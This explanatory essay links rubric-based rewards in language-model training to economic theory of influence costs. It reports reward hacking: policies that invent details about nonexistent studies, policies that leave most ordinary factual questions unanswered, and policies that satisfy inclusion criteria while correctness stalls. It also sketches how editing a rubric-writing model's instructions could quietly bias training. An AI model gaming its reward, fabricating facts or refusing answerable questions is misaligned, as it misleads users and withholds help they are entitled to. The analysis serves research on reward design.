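# Fixed Rubrics in AI Training and the Shift of Influence from Raters to Rubric Authors

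## How a rubric becomes a reward, and who decides what

In reinforcement learning, a stage of training a language model, developers adjust the model so that it produces high-scoring responses more often. The score is called the reward. For tasks without a single right answer, such as giving medical advice or writing an essay, the reward long came from raters, either people or other models, who read a response and judged it as a whole. Developers increasingly compute it from a rubric instead, which is a list of written criteria with weights. A confident tone or a long answer may win over raters who judge freely, even when the content would not, and fixed criteria leave less room for that. The economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts argued that organizations limit the discretion of their decision makers for a related reason, to reduce wasteful attempts to influence them, but conceded that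 someone must still decide the rules. With fixed criteria, attempts at influence may therefore shift from the raters to the people who write the rubric.

### From a rater's judgment to a reward

Researchers call the model in training the policy. In one training step the policy produces several responses to a prompt, something scores them, and an algorithm shifts the model's parameters so that the text of the better-scored responses becomes more probable. A common algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares each response only with the others for the same prompt. If response $i$ earns reward $r_i$, its advantage is

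$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s}$$

where $\bar r$ is the mean reward of the group and $s$ its standard deviation. Responses with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative one less likely. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used groups of 16. A reward of 0.6 means nothing by itself under this scheme; it helps a response in a weak group and hurts it in a strong one. Nor does anything in the process require intent. A turn of phrase that happens to raise the score will spread, whether or not it improves the answer.

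Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes how raters came to supply the score. In the recipe that OpenAI established with InstructGPT in 2022, people compare responses and mark the ones they prefer. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, on these comparisons, and it scores responses in place of the people during training. The raters never have to give a reason for their preferences, which may rest on accuracy, length or tone. The reward model learns whatever features correlate with those preferences, which is why Gunjal and colleagues complain that such models overfit to response length and formatting quirks. A cheaper version replaces the people with a language model that grades each response from 1 to 10. That model is also a rater, because only its own overall judgment determines the grade.

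### The rubric reward

A rubric breaks the judgment into pieces. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, define it as a structured set of explicit criteria, each of which an evaluator can check independently of the rest. A grader, usually another language model, decides whether the response meets each criterion, and arithmetic does the rest. The standard formula, in the form that Gunjal and colleagues give it, is a normalized weighted sum:

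$$r(x,y)=\frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j\,c_j(x,y)}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response, $k$ the number of criteria and $w_j$ the weight of criterion $j$. The grader sets $c_j(x,y)$ to 1 if the response meets criterion $j$ and to 0 if it does not. The numerator is the total weight of the criteria that the response meets, and the denominator is the total weight of all the criteria, so with positive weights the reward runs from 0 to 1 however long the rubric is. With a single criterion, such as "the final answer matches the known answer", the formula gives the pass-or-fail reward that developers use for mathematics and code.

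Some rubrics also assign negative weights to behavior the model should avoid. In the version *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes, the denominator is then the sum of only the positive weights, and scores below 0 become 0 while scores above 1 become 1.

One rubric in the medical training data of Gunjal and colleagues grades answers to a question about how much sodium bicarbonate a 65 kg patient with severe metabolic acidosis should receive in the first four hours. The textbook formula yields 780 mEq, but safe practice is a partial correction of about 150 mEq. The rubric has seven criteria: 5 points for applying the formula, 5 for recommending about 150 mEq, 4 for explaining why the correction is only partial, 3 for showing the steps up to the adjusted dose, 3 for using the patient's data, 2 for interpreting the base deficit, and a deduction of 1 for leaving out the risk of overcorrection.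 Suppose a response applies the formula, uses the data, and interprets the deficit, but recommends the full 780 mEq, about five times the safe dose, without a warning. It earns 10 of the 22 positive points and loses 1, for a reward of 9/22, or about 0.41.

### Five decisions

The formula requires someone to decide which criteria to include, how to word them, how much weight to give each one, how to combine the verdicts, and whether a given response meets a given criterion.

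The rubric author, who may be a person, a company or a model, chooses the criteria. Chen and colleagues report that 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations for HealthBench, a medical benchmark. Gunjal's team at the data company Scale AI had two OpenAI models write the criteria, guided by a reference answer. In other cases, a model drafts the criteria and experts correct them.

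The same author usually chooses the rubric's wording too. A rubric is also a prompt for the grader, and Shan and Shao (2026) note in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* that its phrasing and format can change the scores. The bicarbonate rubric specifies "about 150 mEq", so the grader has to decide whether 200 is close enough. If the author had written "between 140 and 160", the grader would not have to make that decision.

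*How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists several possible sources of weights: rubric designers, data on human preferences, correlations among the criteria, and procedures that adapt the weights during training. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, the model that wrote a rubric labeled each criterion Essential, Important, Optional or Pitfall, and the researchers set the weights for those labels by hand at 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9, respectively. Setting those weights was a substantial part of writing the rubric. In the bicarbonate rubric, the model had valued the pitfall at a fifth of an essential criterion, but under the researchers' weights, avoiding a pitfall is worth nine tenths of one.

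The engineers who set up the training run decide how to combine the verdicts. A plain sum lets a response make up for one failure with successes elsewhere, as in the overdose example. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes a stricter rule that sets the whole reward to zero if a response fails any essential criterion. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, training on a plain sum made medical answers less appropriate by physicians' criteria. Rewarding groups of criteria only when a response met every criterion in the group recovered a third of that loss, with the wording of the criteria unchanged.

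A model can also combine the verdicts itself. In what Gunjal and colleagues call implicit aggregation, the grader model reads the response with the full list of criteria and returns one grade from 1 to 10. The criteria are fixed, but there is no rule for weighing them against each other, so the grader keeps much of the discretion that raters had. This variant gave the strongest results overall in their experiments, so developers have a practical reason to keep some discretion in the system.

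That leaves the verdicts. The grader is often a smaller and cheaper model than the author. In one configuration in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters wrote the rubrics and one with 35 billion applied them. On paper the grader has no say over importance. In practice it has some, as Fan and colleagues show with a short piece of algebra. Call the gain of criterion $j$ the difference between the average score that the grader gives to responses that truly meet it and the average score it gives to those that do not:

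$$\Delta_j = \mathbb{E}[\text{score}\mid\text{met}] - \mathbb{E}[\text{score}\mid\text{not met}]$$

A perfect yes-or-no grader has a gain of 1 on every criterion. A real grader does better on some criteria than on others, so the influence of criterion $j$ on the expected reward is $w_j\Delta_j$, not $w_j$. If two criteria carry equal weight, but one is clear and has a gain of 0.9 while the other is vague and has a gain of 0.3, the clear one has three times the influence. Using the small model Mistral-7B as a yes-or-no grader, Fan's team measured an average gain of 0.71 with a variance of 0.14, a wide spread on a scale with a maximum of 1. A heavy weight on a vague criterion may therefore give the rubric's author little influence over the reward.

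Giving every criterion the same gain can make rankings less accurate. When the same researchers used the true answers to rescale the grader's raw scores this way, the share of response groups with a fully correct ranking fell from 75.3% to 70.3% on one dataset. Part of the reason is that rescaling a weak signal also magnifies its noise.

### One rubric for every prompt, or one for each

A rubric author can write one list for all prompts or a new list for each. Gunjal and colleagues tried both. Their shared rubric had four equally weighted criteria: the response is correct, answers every essential part of the question, stays concise, and meets the user's practical needs. Their prompt-specific rubrics were to have between 7 and 20 items and averaged 7.5. The shared list produced weaker policies, which the researchers attribute to generic criteria missing what a particular prompt demands. For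 example, a general rule about helpfulness won't mention a specific value such as 150 mEq. Lambert describes a common compromise in which developers start from a general rubric for a domain and a supervising model works out the details for each prompt.

The choice affects who holds the influence. Anyone can read four sentences and object to one of them, but checking every criterion in the medical dataset behind *Rubrics as Rewards* would be a large project. The dataset contains about 155,000 criteria for some 20,000 prompts, roughly three times as many criteria as 262 physicians wrote for HealthBench. At that scale, much of the authorship lies in the instructions that tell the rubric-writing model what a rubric is. Gunjal's team shaped every rubric in the set by instructing the model to use the four labels, to give essential criteria a weight of 5 and optional ones 1 or 2, and to keep deductions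 to 1 or 2 points.

### How one weight reverses a ranking

The weights alone can decide which of two responses training encourages. Suppose a user asks for the capital of France and the rubric has three criteria. Response A is just "Paris". Response B names Lyon, adds a sentence of context and ends with a friendly remark.

| Criterion | Original weight | New weight | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
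| Names the right city | 5 | 5 | met | not met |
| Adds a sentence of context | 3 | 3 | not met | met |
| Closes with a friendly remark | 1 | 3 | not met | met |
| Reward under original weights | | | 5/9 | 4/9 |
| Reward under new weights | | | 5/11 | 6/11 |

Under the original weights, the right answer scores higher. If the weight of the friendly remark rises from 1 to 3, the wrong answer scores higher, even though the graders' verdicts and the text of the criteria haven't changed. At a weight of 2, the two responses tie at 5/10. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) point out the general weakness behind this tie in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, which is that a weighted sum can give the same reward to quite different patterns of success and failure.

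The two rewards differ by only 1/9 before the change and 1/11 after, but a small gap can still have a large effect on training because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group. In a group with only these two responses, their advantages are equal in size and opposite in sign, however narrow the gap, so the new weight reverses the update without shrinking it. In a group of 16, the other responses would help set the mean and standard deviation, and the effect on this pair would depend on them.

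*The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) treats a rubric's weights as a claim about relative importance that can be tested against a panel of experts. One of its measures is the share of the score a response keeps when it fails one core criterion and meets all the others. If naming the right city is the core criterion here, response B is such a case, and its share rises from 4/9 to 6/11.

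Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of weights in *Not All Criteria Matter* by holding rubrics and verdicts constant and varying only the weights. On a test of precise instruction following, equal weights picked the preferred response of a pair 72.0% of the time, compared with 76.2% for weights based on a model's pairwise comparisons of the criteria. The difference was smaller on a set of difficult chat prompts, at 80.5% against 81.8%. The researchers then trained policies on each reward. A small Qwen model trained with equal weights won 19.1% of its comparisons on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark, after a correction for length, and one trained with the comparison-based weights won 23.5%.

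Other results point to weaker effects. *BankerToolBench* (2026), a benchmark of investment-banking tasks, reports that its ranking of models stayed fairly stable when its developers tripled the weights of one category of criteria at a time. Averaging over many tasks probably explains much of this stability, and it protects training less because training compares responses prompt by prompt. But averaging cannot explain the result of an experiment by Gunjal and colleagues, who trained one policy with importance labels and one without. The policy trained without them scored slightly higher on HealthBench, 38.8% against 37.2%. A change in weights that reverses the ranking of two responses may have little effect on the finished policy.

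## Influence costs in organizations, and what happens when rules replace judgment

Employers had to choose between judgment and fixed criteria long before AI developers did. A company can let its managers promote whomever they think best, or it can promote by seniority and accept that the longest-serving candidate will sometimes be the wrong one. Milgrom and Roberts explain why a company may want the seniority rule even though managers with a free choice could still pick the senior candidate whenever that is the right decision (in a chapter of *Perspectives on Positive Political Economy*, edited by James Alt and Kenneth Shepsle, 1990).

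People inside an organization try to affect its decisions. A candidate for promotion polishes a résumé, and a division head presents the figures that favor a bigger budget. Milgrom and Roberts call such efforts influence activities when people make them for private benefit. Influence costs are the organization's losses from these activities and from its efforts to limit them.

Influence costs arise even when managers are wise and honest. Where decision makers have discretion, meaning that no rule settles the choice for them, some will take bribes, favor a protégé or interfere simply because they think managers ought to. An organization can reduce these failings by appointing wise and honest people and giving them a stake in its performance, so Milgrom and Roberts treat the failings separately from influence costs. Even an incorruptible manager has to decide who gets a post, and the candidates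 who want it still have a reason to try to influence the decision.

### Why a manager cannot simply promise to ignore influence

Managers can try to limit influence costs by ignoring attempts at influence and punishing the worst of them. Milgrom and Roberts assume that organizations do this wherever they can, and they use a promotion to explain why it often fails. Suppose a company announces in January that the most productive member of a team will get a vacant senior post in December. The company makes this promise to get a year of hard work, but by December the work is done and the promotion decision can't change it. The manager now sees that another candidate, with better training and credentials, appears more suited to the job. Promoting that person is best for the company, so the manager breaks the promise. The team can foresee this in January, so its members spend part of the year collecting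 credentials instead of doing the work the company wanted.

Economists call such a promise dynamically inconsistent, because whoever makes it will want to break it when the time comes to keep it. The manager in the example has good reason to break it, since the credentials carry real information about who would do the job well, and once that information is available, using it is best. A written contract would help only if the parties could describe in advance every circumstance that might matter. Milgrom and Roberts think they can't, because people fail to foresee contingencies, natural language is ambiguous, and adding fine distinctions to a contract may only produce more cases that fall between two clauses or under both.

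Managers also depend on the employees whose lobbying they would like to ignore, because those with the most at stake in a decision often know the most about it. The US Congress, for example, has to rely on the armed services for information about military spending, knowing that they may slant it. Congress cannot separate the motives behind a request, because rivalry between the services, personal ambition and sincere concern for national security all give officers reason to make the same request. Even if Congress knew their motives, it would not know what information the officers had.

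Milgrom and Roberts use Tenneco's purchase of Houston Oil and Minerals in late 1980 as an example of a company that promised restraint and could not keep to it. Tenneco, then the largest American conglomerate, resolved to run Houston as an independent subsidiary. Houston had paid large production bonuses to key people. Within a year of the purchase, it had lost 34% of its management, 25% of its exploration staff and 19% of its production staff, and a Tenneco executive spoke of the need to apply one standard of pay to everyone. Employees elsewhere in Tenneco may have envied the bonuses and pressed for equal treatment, or headquarters may have seen a chance to cut wages and misjudged the result. Milgrom and Roberts cannot tell which, so the case is weak evidence for the effect of influence in particular, but it illustrates their broader point that an authority able to intervene has trouble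 committing itself not to.

### What influence costs, and what preventing it costs

The most direct influence cost is lost work. Employees spend time finding out what is on the agenda and how to shape it, withhold information from colleagues, or avoid a risky but profitable investment because a failure would damage their careers. Managers add to the loss by making bad decisions when they have to act on reports they know are incomplete or slanted. Milgrom and Roberts also count the organization's precautions against lobbying as an influence cost, because it would not need them if there were no lobbying.

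One such precaution, used by some universities, is to make each school live on its own revenue, so that a faculty gains little by complaining to the central administration that another school pays better. Japanese firms, as the chapter describes them, consult employees widely. Lifetime employment, narrow pay gaps and promotion by seniority make this safe, because employees have little to gain from slanting their advice. Each precaution also has drawbacks. Less qualified people end up in important positions, valued employees leave because they cannot get a raise, money stays in a division that does not need it, and managers who have restricted communication decide without information they could have had by asking.

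A rigid rule is efficient only when the wasted effort and slanted advice it prevents outweigh the good decisions it forbids. Milgrom (1988), in *Employment Contracts, Influence Activities, and Efficient Organization Design*, argues that an organization should limit discretion most where a decision matters a great deal to employees and very little to the organization. Employment contracts usually fail to compensate workers for decisions made after they are hired, and changing jobs is costly, so workers have good reason to fight over those decisions. For example, a hospital runs equally well whichever of two equally able nurses works the night shift, so a fixed rota does it almost no harm and keeps the nurses from lobbying the head nurse. A fixed rule is less suitable for choosing the hospital's next director, because a bad appointment could do more harm than the lobbying.

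### Powell's model of the closed door

Powell (2012), in *An Influence-Cost Model of Firm Boundaries and Organizational Practices*, turned this trade-off into a formal model with two managers, L and R, who have to work together. In the version that bears most on rules, L makes two decisions that affect them both. The right decisions depend on something neither can observe directly, such as what customers want, and the two managers would disagree somewhat even if they could observe it. L relies on a report. R can slant it, for instance by altering the questions in a consumer focus group, but the time comes out of other work. The amount of effort that R puts into slanting the report is

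$$\lambda_R = 2\,\alpha_R\,\Delta\,\varphi$$

where 2 is the number of decisions that L controls, $\alpha_R$ is how much R cares about each of them, $\Delta$ is the distance between the two managers' ideal decisions, and $\varphi$, between 0 and 1, is the weight that L gives to the report. R tries harder when more is at stake, when the two disagree more and when L pays closer attention.

L knows how much R stands to gain, works out how far R will slant the report, and subtracts that amount before deciding. R has to slant the report anyway, because L would subtract the same amount from an honest report and the decision would go against R. R's effort is wasted because it changes no decision.

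Now suppose the managers adopt a closed-door policy, under which L receives no report and decides on prior knowledge alone. R has nothing left to slant. The policy saves the cost of R's effort, which Powell sets at $\lambda_R^2/2$, and gives up the information in the report. It is worthwhile when

$$2\,\alpha_R^2\,\Delta^2\varphi^2 \;>\; \frac{\varphi\,(\alpha_L+\alpha_R)}{h}$$

The left side is the cost of the influence activity, and the right side is the value to both managers of the lost information. The symbol $h$ stands for the precision of what the managers know without the report. If they already know a lot, $h$ is large and the report adds little.

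Whether the managers should keep the door open can depend on how far apart their ideal decisions are. Suppose both managers care equally, with $\alpha_L=\alpha_R=1$, and the report is as precise as their prior knowledge, so that $h=1$ and $\varphi=1/2$. The information is then worth 1. If their ideal decisions are 1 apart, R's effort is 1 and costs 1/2, so they should keep the door open. If the ideals are 2 apart, the same report is still worth 1, but R's effort doubles to 2 and its cost quadruples to 2, so they should close the door.

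Powell uses this result to reinterpret a well-known finding about management. Nicholas Bloom and John Van Reenen scored manufacturing plants from 1 to 5 on eighteen practices, such as how they decide on promotions, and found that firms with low scores also had lower sales and profits. In Powell's model, severe disagreement causes both the poor performance and the rigid practices that earn low scores, and an outsider who forced a struggling firm to relax those practices would make it perform worse. The argument assumes that firms choose their practices well. Powell concedes that some may keep bad ones through ignorance or error, and those firms could benefit from relaxing them.

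Besides adopting rules, an organization can reduce influence costs by dividing control. If each manager controls one decision, R and L both lobby, and with equal stakes their total effort is the same as before. But the work they give up is worth half as much, because each sets aside only the least important tasks. If both decisions went to someone at headquarters who was unbiased but uninformed, that person might decide well, Powell notes, but would attract a lot of lobbying. A later draft, *An Influence-Cost Model of Organizational Practices and Firm Boundaries* (2013), uses IBM to illustrate the influence costs of concentrating control. After IBM took authority away from its personal computer division in 1984, the division's head regularly spent several days a week at headquarters in Armonk, New York, on internal politics and approvals. IBM eventually changed its reporting structure, which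 left less room for such activity but also led to the loss of its early lead in the industry.

An important limit of Powell's model as a guide to rules is that nobody lobbies over the closed-door policy itself. L and R agree on it before either has anything to report, with side payments if necessary. Powell therefore calculates the value of a rule only for an organization that can adopt it without a struggle.

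### A laboratory test

Direct evidence on influence activities is scarce, partly because people have reason to hide them. Corgnet, Martin and colleagues (2015), in *On the Merit of Equal Pay*, got around this by creating small organizations in a laboratory. They recruited 248 students and put them in groups of one manager and three workers. For five ten-minute periods, participants could add up tables of 36 small numbers or browse the internet. The group earned 60 cents for each correct answer and lost 30 cents for each wrong one. The manager always kept 40% of the group's earnings. In some groups the workers split the remaining 60% equally, and in others the manager divided it among them at will.

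In half of the groups under each pay scheme, workers had an extra button that let them inflate their output as shown on the manager's screen. Using it froze their own screen for 30 seconds, about half the time they needed to complete a table. Under discretionary pay, 55.0% of workers used the button in an average period, and those who did inflated their output by 46% on average. Workers in these groups spent 79.0% of their time on the task, compared with 85.4% in groups without the button.

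Workers who exaggerated their output by no more than two tables raised their share of the workers' money by about 3.9 percentage points, after the researchers adjusted for what each had really produced. Larger exaggerations brought no such gain. Managers knew the group's true total, so they could tell that someone had inflated the figures but often not who.

Equal pay gives workers no financial reason to press the button. Corgnet and colleagues found that groups with equal pay produced more than groups with discretionary pay when the button was available, but less when it wasn't. This reversal is the theory's central prediction, that a rule that looks inefficient becomes the better choice once people can manipulate the judgment it replaces. Still, even under equal pay, 35.8% of workers pressed the button in an average period. The researchers suggest that some people care how the manager ranks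 them even when no money depends on it. They doubt that curiosity explains much of the behavior, because the behavior did not fade over the five periods.

As in Powell's model, nobody in the laboratory could lobby for one pay scheme over the other, because the experimenters assigned the schemes, whereas a real company would have to choose one.

### Who decides the rules

Milgrom and Roberts raise this difficulty themselves near the end of their chapter. Either a central authority or the parties, through bargaining, must decide the rules, and "presumably their general applicability renders the stakes large". A promotion rule matters to every candidate for as long as the company keeps it, not just to the handful competing for one post. Anyone who can foresee how the rule will work therefore has more to gain from shaping it than from winning over the manager in one case.

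They argue that influence over rules can nevertheless stay modest. Their reasoning contains three conditions:

1. The organization sets the rules well before anyone applies them.
2. At that time, nobody can predict to any great extent who will gain from the rules and who will lose.
3. The rules are hard to change afterwards, either because change is slow and difficult or because it needs the consent of nearly everyone with a stake in them.

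Milgrom and Roberts want rules to come early "so that their predictable distributional consequences are small", which makes the early date in condition 1 a means of achieving the ignorance in condition 2. This will often work. Recruits who have just joined a company don't know which of them will be up for promotion in fifteen years, so they can discuss the criteria with some detachment. But an early date does not guarantee ignorance. If a government announces a sugar tax that will start in ten years, sugar producers already know that they will lose and will fight it immediately.

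Condition 3 protects the other two. Suppose the recruits agree on promotion criteria and the company can reopen them at any time. Fifteen years later, each recruit knows which criteria would help them, and the company may have honest reasons to revise the criteria, since it has learned more about what makes a good manager. The company is then in the same position as the manager in December, because reopening the rule is a discretionary decision and people will try to influence it. Anyone who fixes a rubric for an AI model and can later revise it faces the same problem.

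Making a rule hard to change also makes its mistakes hard to correct. Milgrom and Roberts make a related point about contracts. The more uncertain the parties are about what the future will require, the more often a rigid contract will lead them to bad decisions. Conditions 2 and 3 are therefore in some tension. Ignorance about the future keeps the people writing a rule impartial, but it also makes them more likely to write a poor one, which condition 3 then requires everyone to keep.

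Milgrom and Roberts also hedge the claim. They say only that under the three conditions the costs of influence over rules "may be small relative to the potential gains", not that the influence disappears. They offer no model or data to support this. Their examples include the constitutional limits on the English crown after the Glorious Revolution of 1688, which other scholars credit with large economic gains, and union contracts that govern layoffs and job assignments. These examples illustrate the benefits of limiting discretion, but not how much effort people spent on shaping the limits.

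A written rule still has to be interpreted, so people can try to influence its interpreters as well as its author. Courts mostly enforce rules and have to justify their decisions by them, but some laws are vague enough to leave judges a lot of latitude. Milgrom and Roberts thought that American courts of the 1980s were using more of this latitude in injury and liability cases, as novel legal arguments won more often. Litigants responded by spending heavily on new arguments. The chapter explains caps on damages as a way to make such efforts less rewarding.

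### Executives and the measures of their own performance

Executive pay offers a test, because companies often replace the board's overall judgment of a chief executive with an incentive contract. The contract ties pay to measures such as stock returns and accounting profits. Suppose the stock returned 10% in a year and the accounting return was 2%. If the two measures count equally, the combined score is 6. If the board decides after the fact that the stock should count for 80%, the score rises to 8.4, though the company has done no better. A chief executive who can influence the board's choice of weights can therefore raise the score without disputing the results.

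In *Are Incentive Contracts Rigged by Powerful CEOs?* (2010, published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2011), Morse, Nanda and Seru argue that powerful chief executives get their boards to shift weight in pay contracts toward whichever performance measures turned out better. In their account, the executives can do this because they know more than their boards and outsiders cannot easily see into the contracts. If they are right, pay should follow the better of two performance measures, and more strongly at companies with powerful chief executives. They report such a pattern in pay data, along with a loss in company value where the weights shifted.

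The evidence is indirect because nobody observed executives lobbying boards, and Wan (2014), in *Incentive Contracts are not Rigged by Powerful CEOs*, interprets the data differently. According to Wan, almost all companies change their incentive contracts after the fact, whether or not the chief executive is powerful. The original analysis had no separate term for this general tendency, so its estimate for powerful executives included all of it. When Wan added the term, the estimated effect of power fell by 55% and was no longer statistically significant. Wan also objects to including newly hired executives, who often receive large starting packages and could not have rigged a contract written before they arrived.

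Morse, Nanda and Seru (2014), in *Compensation Rigging by Powerful CEOs*, replied that Wan had measured performance in a way that put accounting returns 14 percentage points above stock returns. Accounting returns are then nearly always the better of the two measures, and the few exceptions are mostly outliers, so there is little left to test. They added new comparisons between companies and pointed again to the loss in value, which they think an innocent revision of contracts cannot explain.

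The exchange leaves open how much power matters. The estimate fell by 55% and lost significance, but it did not fall to zero, and the statistical choices on both sides affect the answer. Boards may also have a benign reason to revise the weights, if they learn during the year which measure better reflects an executive's work. The manager had the same excellent reason for breaking the January promise. But a board that revises weights in light of results, even for the good of the company, gives its chief executive a reason to try to influence the revision. Of the three conditions, the original contract meets the one on timing, but condition 3 fails if the board can easily change the contract. By the time the board revises it, condition 2 has failed as well, because everyone knows which weights would pay the most.

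When a board compares its chief executive's pay with pay at other companies, its choice of companies leaves room for influence. If the board targets the middle of the group, that choice determines the pay target, even though it looks like a technical step. A chief executive would gain from a high-paying group, and one who also chairs the board might get it more easily. A high-paying group isn't necessarily a sign of influence, though, because a company with an unusually able chief executive has to worry that better-paying rivals might hire that person away.

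### Business comments on draft regulations

Governments write rules in public more often than boards do, which lets readers compare a draft with the final text. Under the American notice-and-comment procedure, a federal agency publishes a proposed regulation, accepts written comments from anyone, and then issues the final version. Businesses with money at stake have a reason to comment.

If a final rule moves toward what businesses asked for, the procedure may be working as it should. A manufacturer knows what a safety requirement will cost and whether the equipment to meet it exists, and an agency that revises a draft to reflect this information has made a better rule. Comparing drafts with final rules cannot easily separate useful information from successful pressure. It also misses any influence interested parties had before the agency published its draft.

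Regulations come closer to meeting condition 3 than pay contracts do, since an agency generally has to go through notice and comment again to amend one. They do less well on condition 2, because companies that comment on a draft can often estimate to the dollar what a definition or threshold would cost them. When companies can predict the effects this well, a rule that is hard to change is worth more effort to influence, because whoever wins favorable wording at the start will keep the benefit for years.

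## Why fixing the criteria may move pressure to the rubric author

Companies comment on a draft regulation because its wording will bind them for years. A rubric's wording applies to every response it scores, so people who care what a model says have a similar reason to care about the rubric. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have applied influence-cost theory to AI feedback in published work, so the case that pressure shifts to the rubric author rests on related research and much inference.

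Much of the related work treats the reward as a contract. According to *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield were the first to do so, in 2019, and they explained reward hacking as the result of what the contract leaves out. In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) adapt a model by Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom in which workers neglect the tasks their employer cannot measure. In *Alignment as Institutional Design*, Chai (2026) draws on Ronald Coase and other economists to argue for building competition into an AI system's internal structure instead of correcting its outputs case by case.

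*Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) is the closest application. It compares the policy to a firm and the model that scores it to a regulator. It draws on the theory of rent-seeking, which studies the resources that firms and citizens waste on winning favors from government. Milgrom and Roberts thought their own theory fitted well with rent-seeking theory, but objected to its presumption that only government causes such waste. All of these accounts take the designer of the evaluation as given.

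### The argument in four steps

1. Training moves a policy toward whatever its evaluator rewards. Researchers have measured this.
2. Fixed criteria leave less room to sway the judgment of a response. The evidence is partial, because graders keep some discretion over vague criteria.
3. Decisions that raters used to make pass to the rubric author, and each one applies to many responses. This follows from the way a rubric works.
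4. Anyone who can affect the author's decisions may gain more from doing so than from swaying a rater. This is an inference from the economics of organizations, and it matters only if authors respond to the pressure.

Wang, Du and colleagues measured step 1 by training small Qwen and Llama policies against two reward models, one built on Qwen and the other on Llama. Both reward models had learned from the same preference data and picked the better of two responses about 80% of the time, but neither could verify facts. The Qwen reward model scored confident details higher than honest uncertainty, and policies trained against it invented details about nonexistent studies, laws and companies in 97% to 100% of tests. Policies trained against the Llama reward model did this in only 17% and 30% of tests, but they left 67% and 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, typically explaining how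 to look up the answer instead. Before this training, the two policies had left 10% and 21% unanswered.

Those reward models are raters, but *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a related pattern for rubrics. In the collections it covers, 90.2% of the weight is on criteria that a response meets by including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and 8.6% is on criteria that require it to be correct or avoid a fault. After training, policies met many more of the content criteria, while their performance on the others stayed flat or declined.

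Wang and Huang's model shows how much can depend on the decision to include a criterion. They describe quality as a list of dimensions and give each an effective weight, which determines how much effort the policy devotes to it:

$$\tilde w_i=\begin{cases}\lambda r_i+(1-\lambda)w_i & \text{if the evaluation covers dimension } i\\(1-\lambda)w_i & \text{if it does not}\end{cases}$$

Here $w_i$ is the dimension's true importance to the developer, $r_i$ is its weight in the evaluation, and $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, is how strongly the evaluation drives the policy's behavior. Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.8 and a dimension has a true importance of 1. If the rubric omits the dimension, its effective weight is 0.2. If the rubric author adds a criterion for it with a weight of 1, its effective weight rises fivefold, to 1. Effort is limited in the model, so some of the extra attention comes from other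 dimensions.

### Stakes and responsiveness

A simple condition describes when someone has reason to try to influence a decision:

$$p \times S > c$$

The responsiveness $p$ is the probability that an attempt changes the decision, the stakes $S$ are what the change is worth to the person attempting it, and $c$ is what that person gives up by trying. Powell's formula for a manager's effort also multiplies stakes by responsiveness, so this is a cruder version of the same idea.

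Suppose a rater judges 100 responses, one criterion in a shared rubric is used to score 100,000, and every response is worth the same to someone trying to influence the outcome. If the rater gives way to 20% of attempts, each attempt sways 20 responses on average. If the rubric author gives way to only 1%, each attempt still sways 1,000 responses on average, 50 times as many. If influencing either person takes the same effort, the incentives are equal only when the author gives way 1,000 times less often than the rater, or once in 5,000 attempts.

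Fixing the criteria can create an incentive to exert influence where none existed before, even if the total at stake stays the same. If a thousand raters judge 100 responses each, anyone who wanted to sway all 100,000 judgments would need a thousand separate attempts. If each response is worth one cent to that person and an attempt costs $5, even a rater who always gives way is not worth approaching, because 100 responses are worth only $1. A fixed criterion governs all 100,000 responses, which are worth $1,000, so an attempt to influence its author is worthwhile if it has more than a 0.5% chance of success.

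Raters whose comparisons train a reward model also affect responses they never see, but this does not necessarily change the ratio. If a thousand raters supply equal amounts of data and influence is proportional to data supplied, each has a thousandth of the raters' total influence on the reward model's judgments.

But the factor of 1,000 is too high for many criteria, because a rater decides the whole score and a criterion decides only part of it. In the bicarbonate rubric, the criterion for using the patient's data carries 3 of the 22 positive points. Applied to 100,000 responses, a criterion with that share of the reward counts for as much as about 13,600 full judgments, which lowers the factor to 136. A criterion also has no effect on a GRPO update if every response in the group meets it or none does, since it then adds the same amount to every reward. If responses differ on the criterion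 in only one group in ten, the factor falls to about 14. These adjustments are rough, because a lightly weighted criterion can decide the whole update when responses are nearly tied on everything else.

Concentrating influence in a shared criterion also makes protection cheaper. A $1,000 review of the criterion adds one cent per response, while the same review of one rater's work adds $10 per response. A developer can therefore afford to examine the criterion much more closely than any one rater, which could make the author much less responsive to pressure. Whether that reduction would be enough is an empirical question.

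### When every prompt has its own rubric

When each prompt has its own rubric, each criterion influences less of the training. *Autorubric* (2026) describes a training run on 402 prompts, with an average of 7.44 expert-curated criteria per prompt. The researchers used about 80% of the prompts for training and went through them five times. If the policy produced 16 responses to a prompt each time, as in the experiments of Gunjal and colleagues, each criterion scored 80 responses, slightly fewer than the rater in the example. A single criterion shared by all the training prompts would have scored about 25,700. Someone who wanted the policy to adopt a certain habit everywhere would have had to add a criterion for it to about 320 separate rubrics.

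If one model writes all the rubrics, the stakes become concentrated again. With a dataset the size of the medical one in *Rubrics as Rewards*, about 20,000 prompts, and 16 responses per prompt, one pass produces 320,000 responses. Suppose the author model tends to reward advice to see a doctor and adds a criterion for it to a quarter of the rubrics. Each of these criteria scores only 16 responses in that pass, but together they score 80,000. Someone who can edit the author model's instructions could produce the same effect by adding one sentence. A reviewer who read a few of the rubrics might not notice, because the criterion would look reasonable in each.

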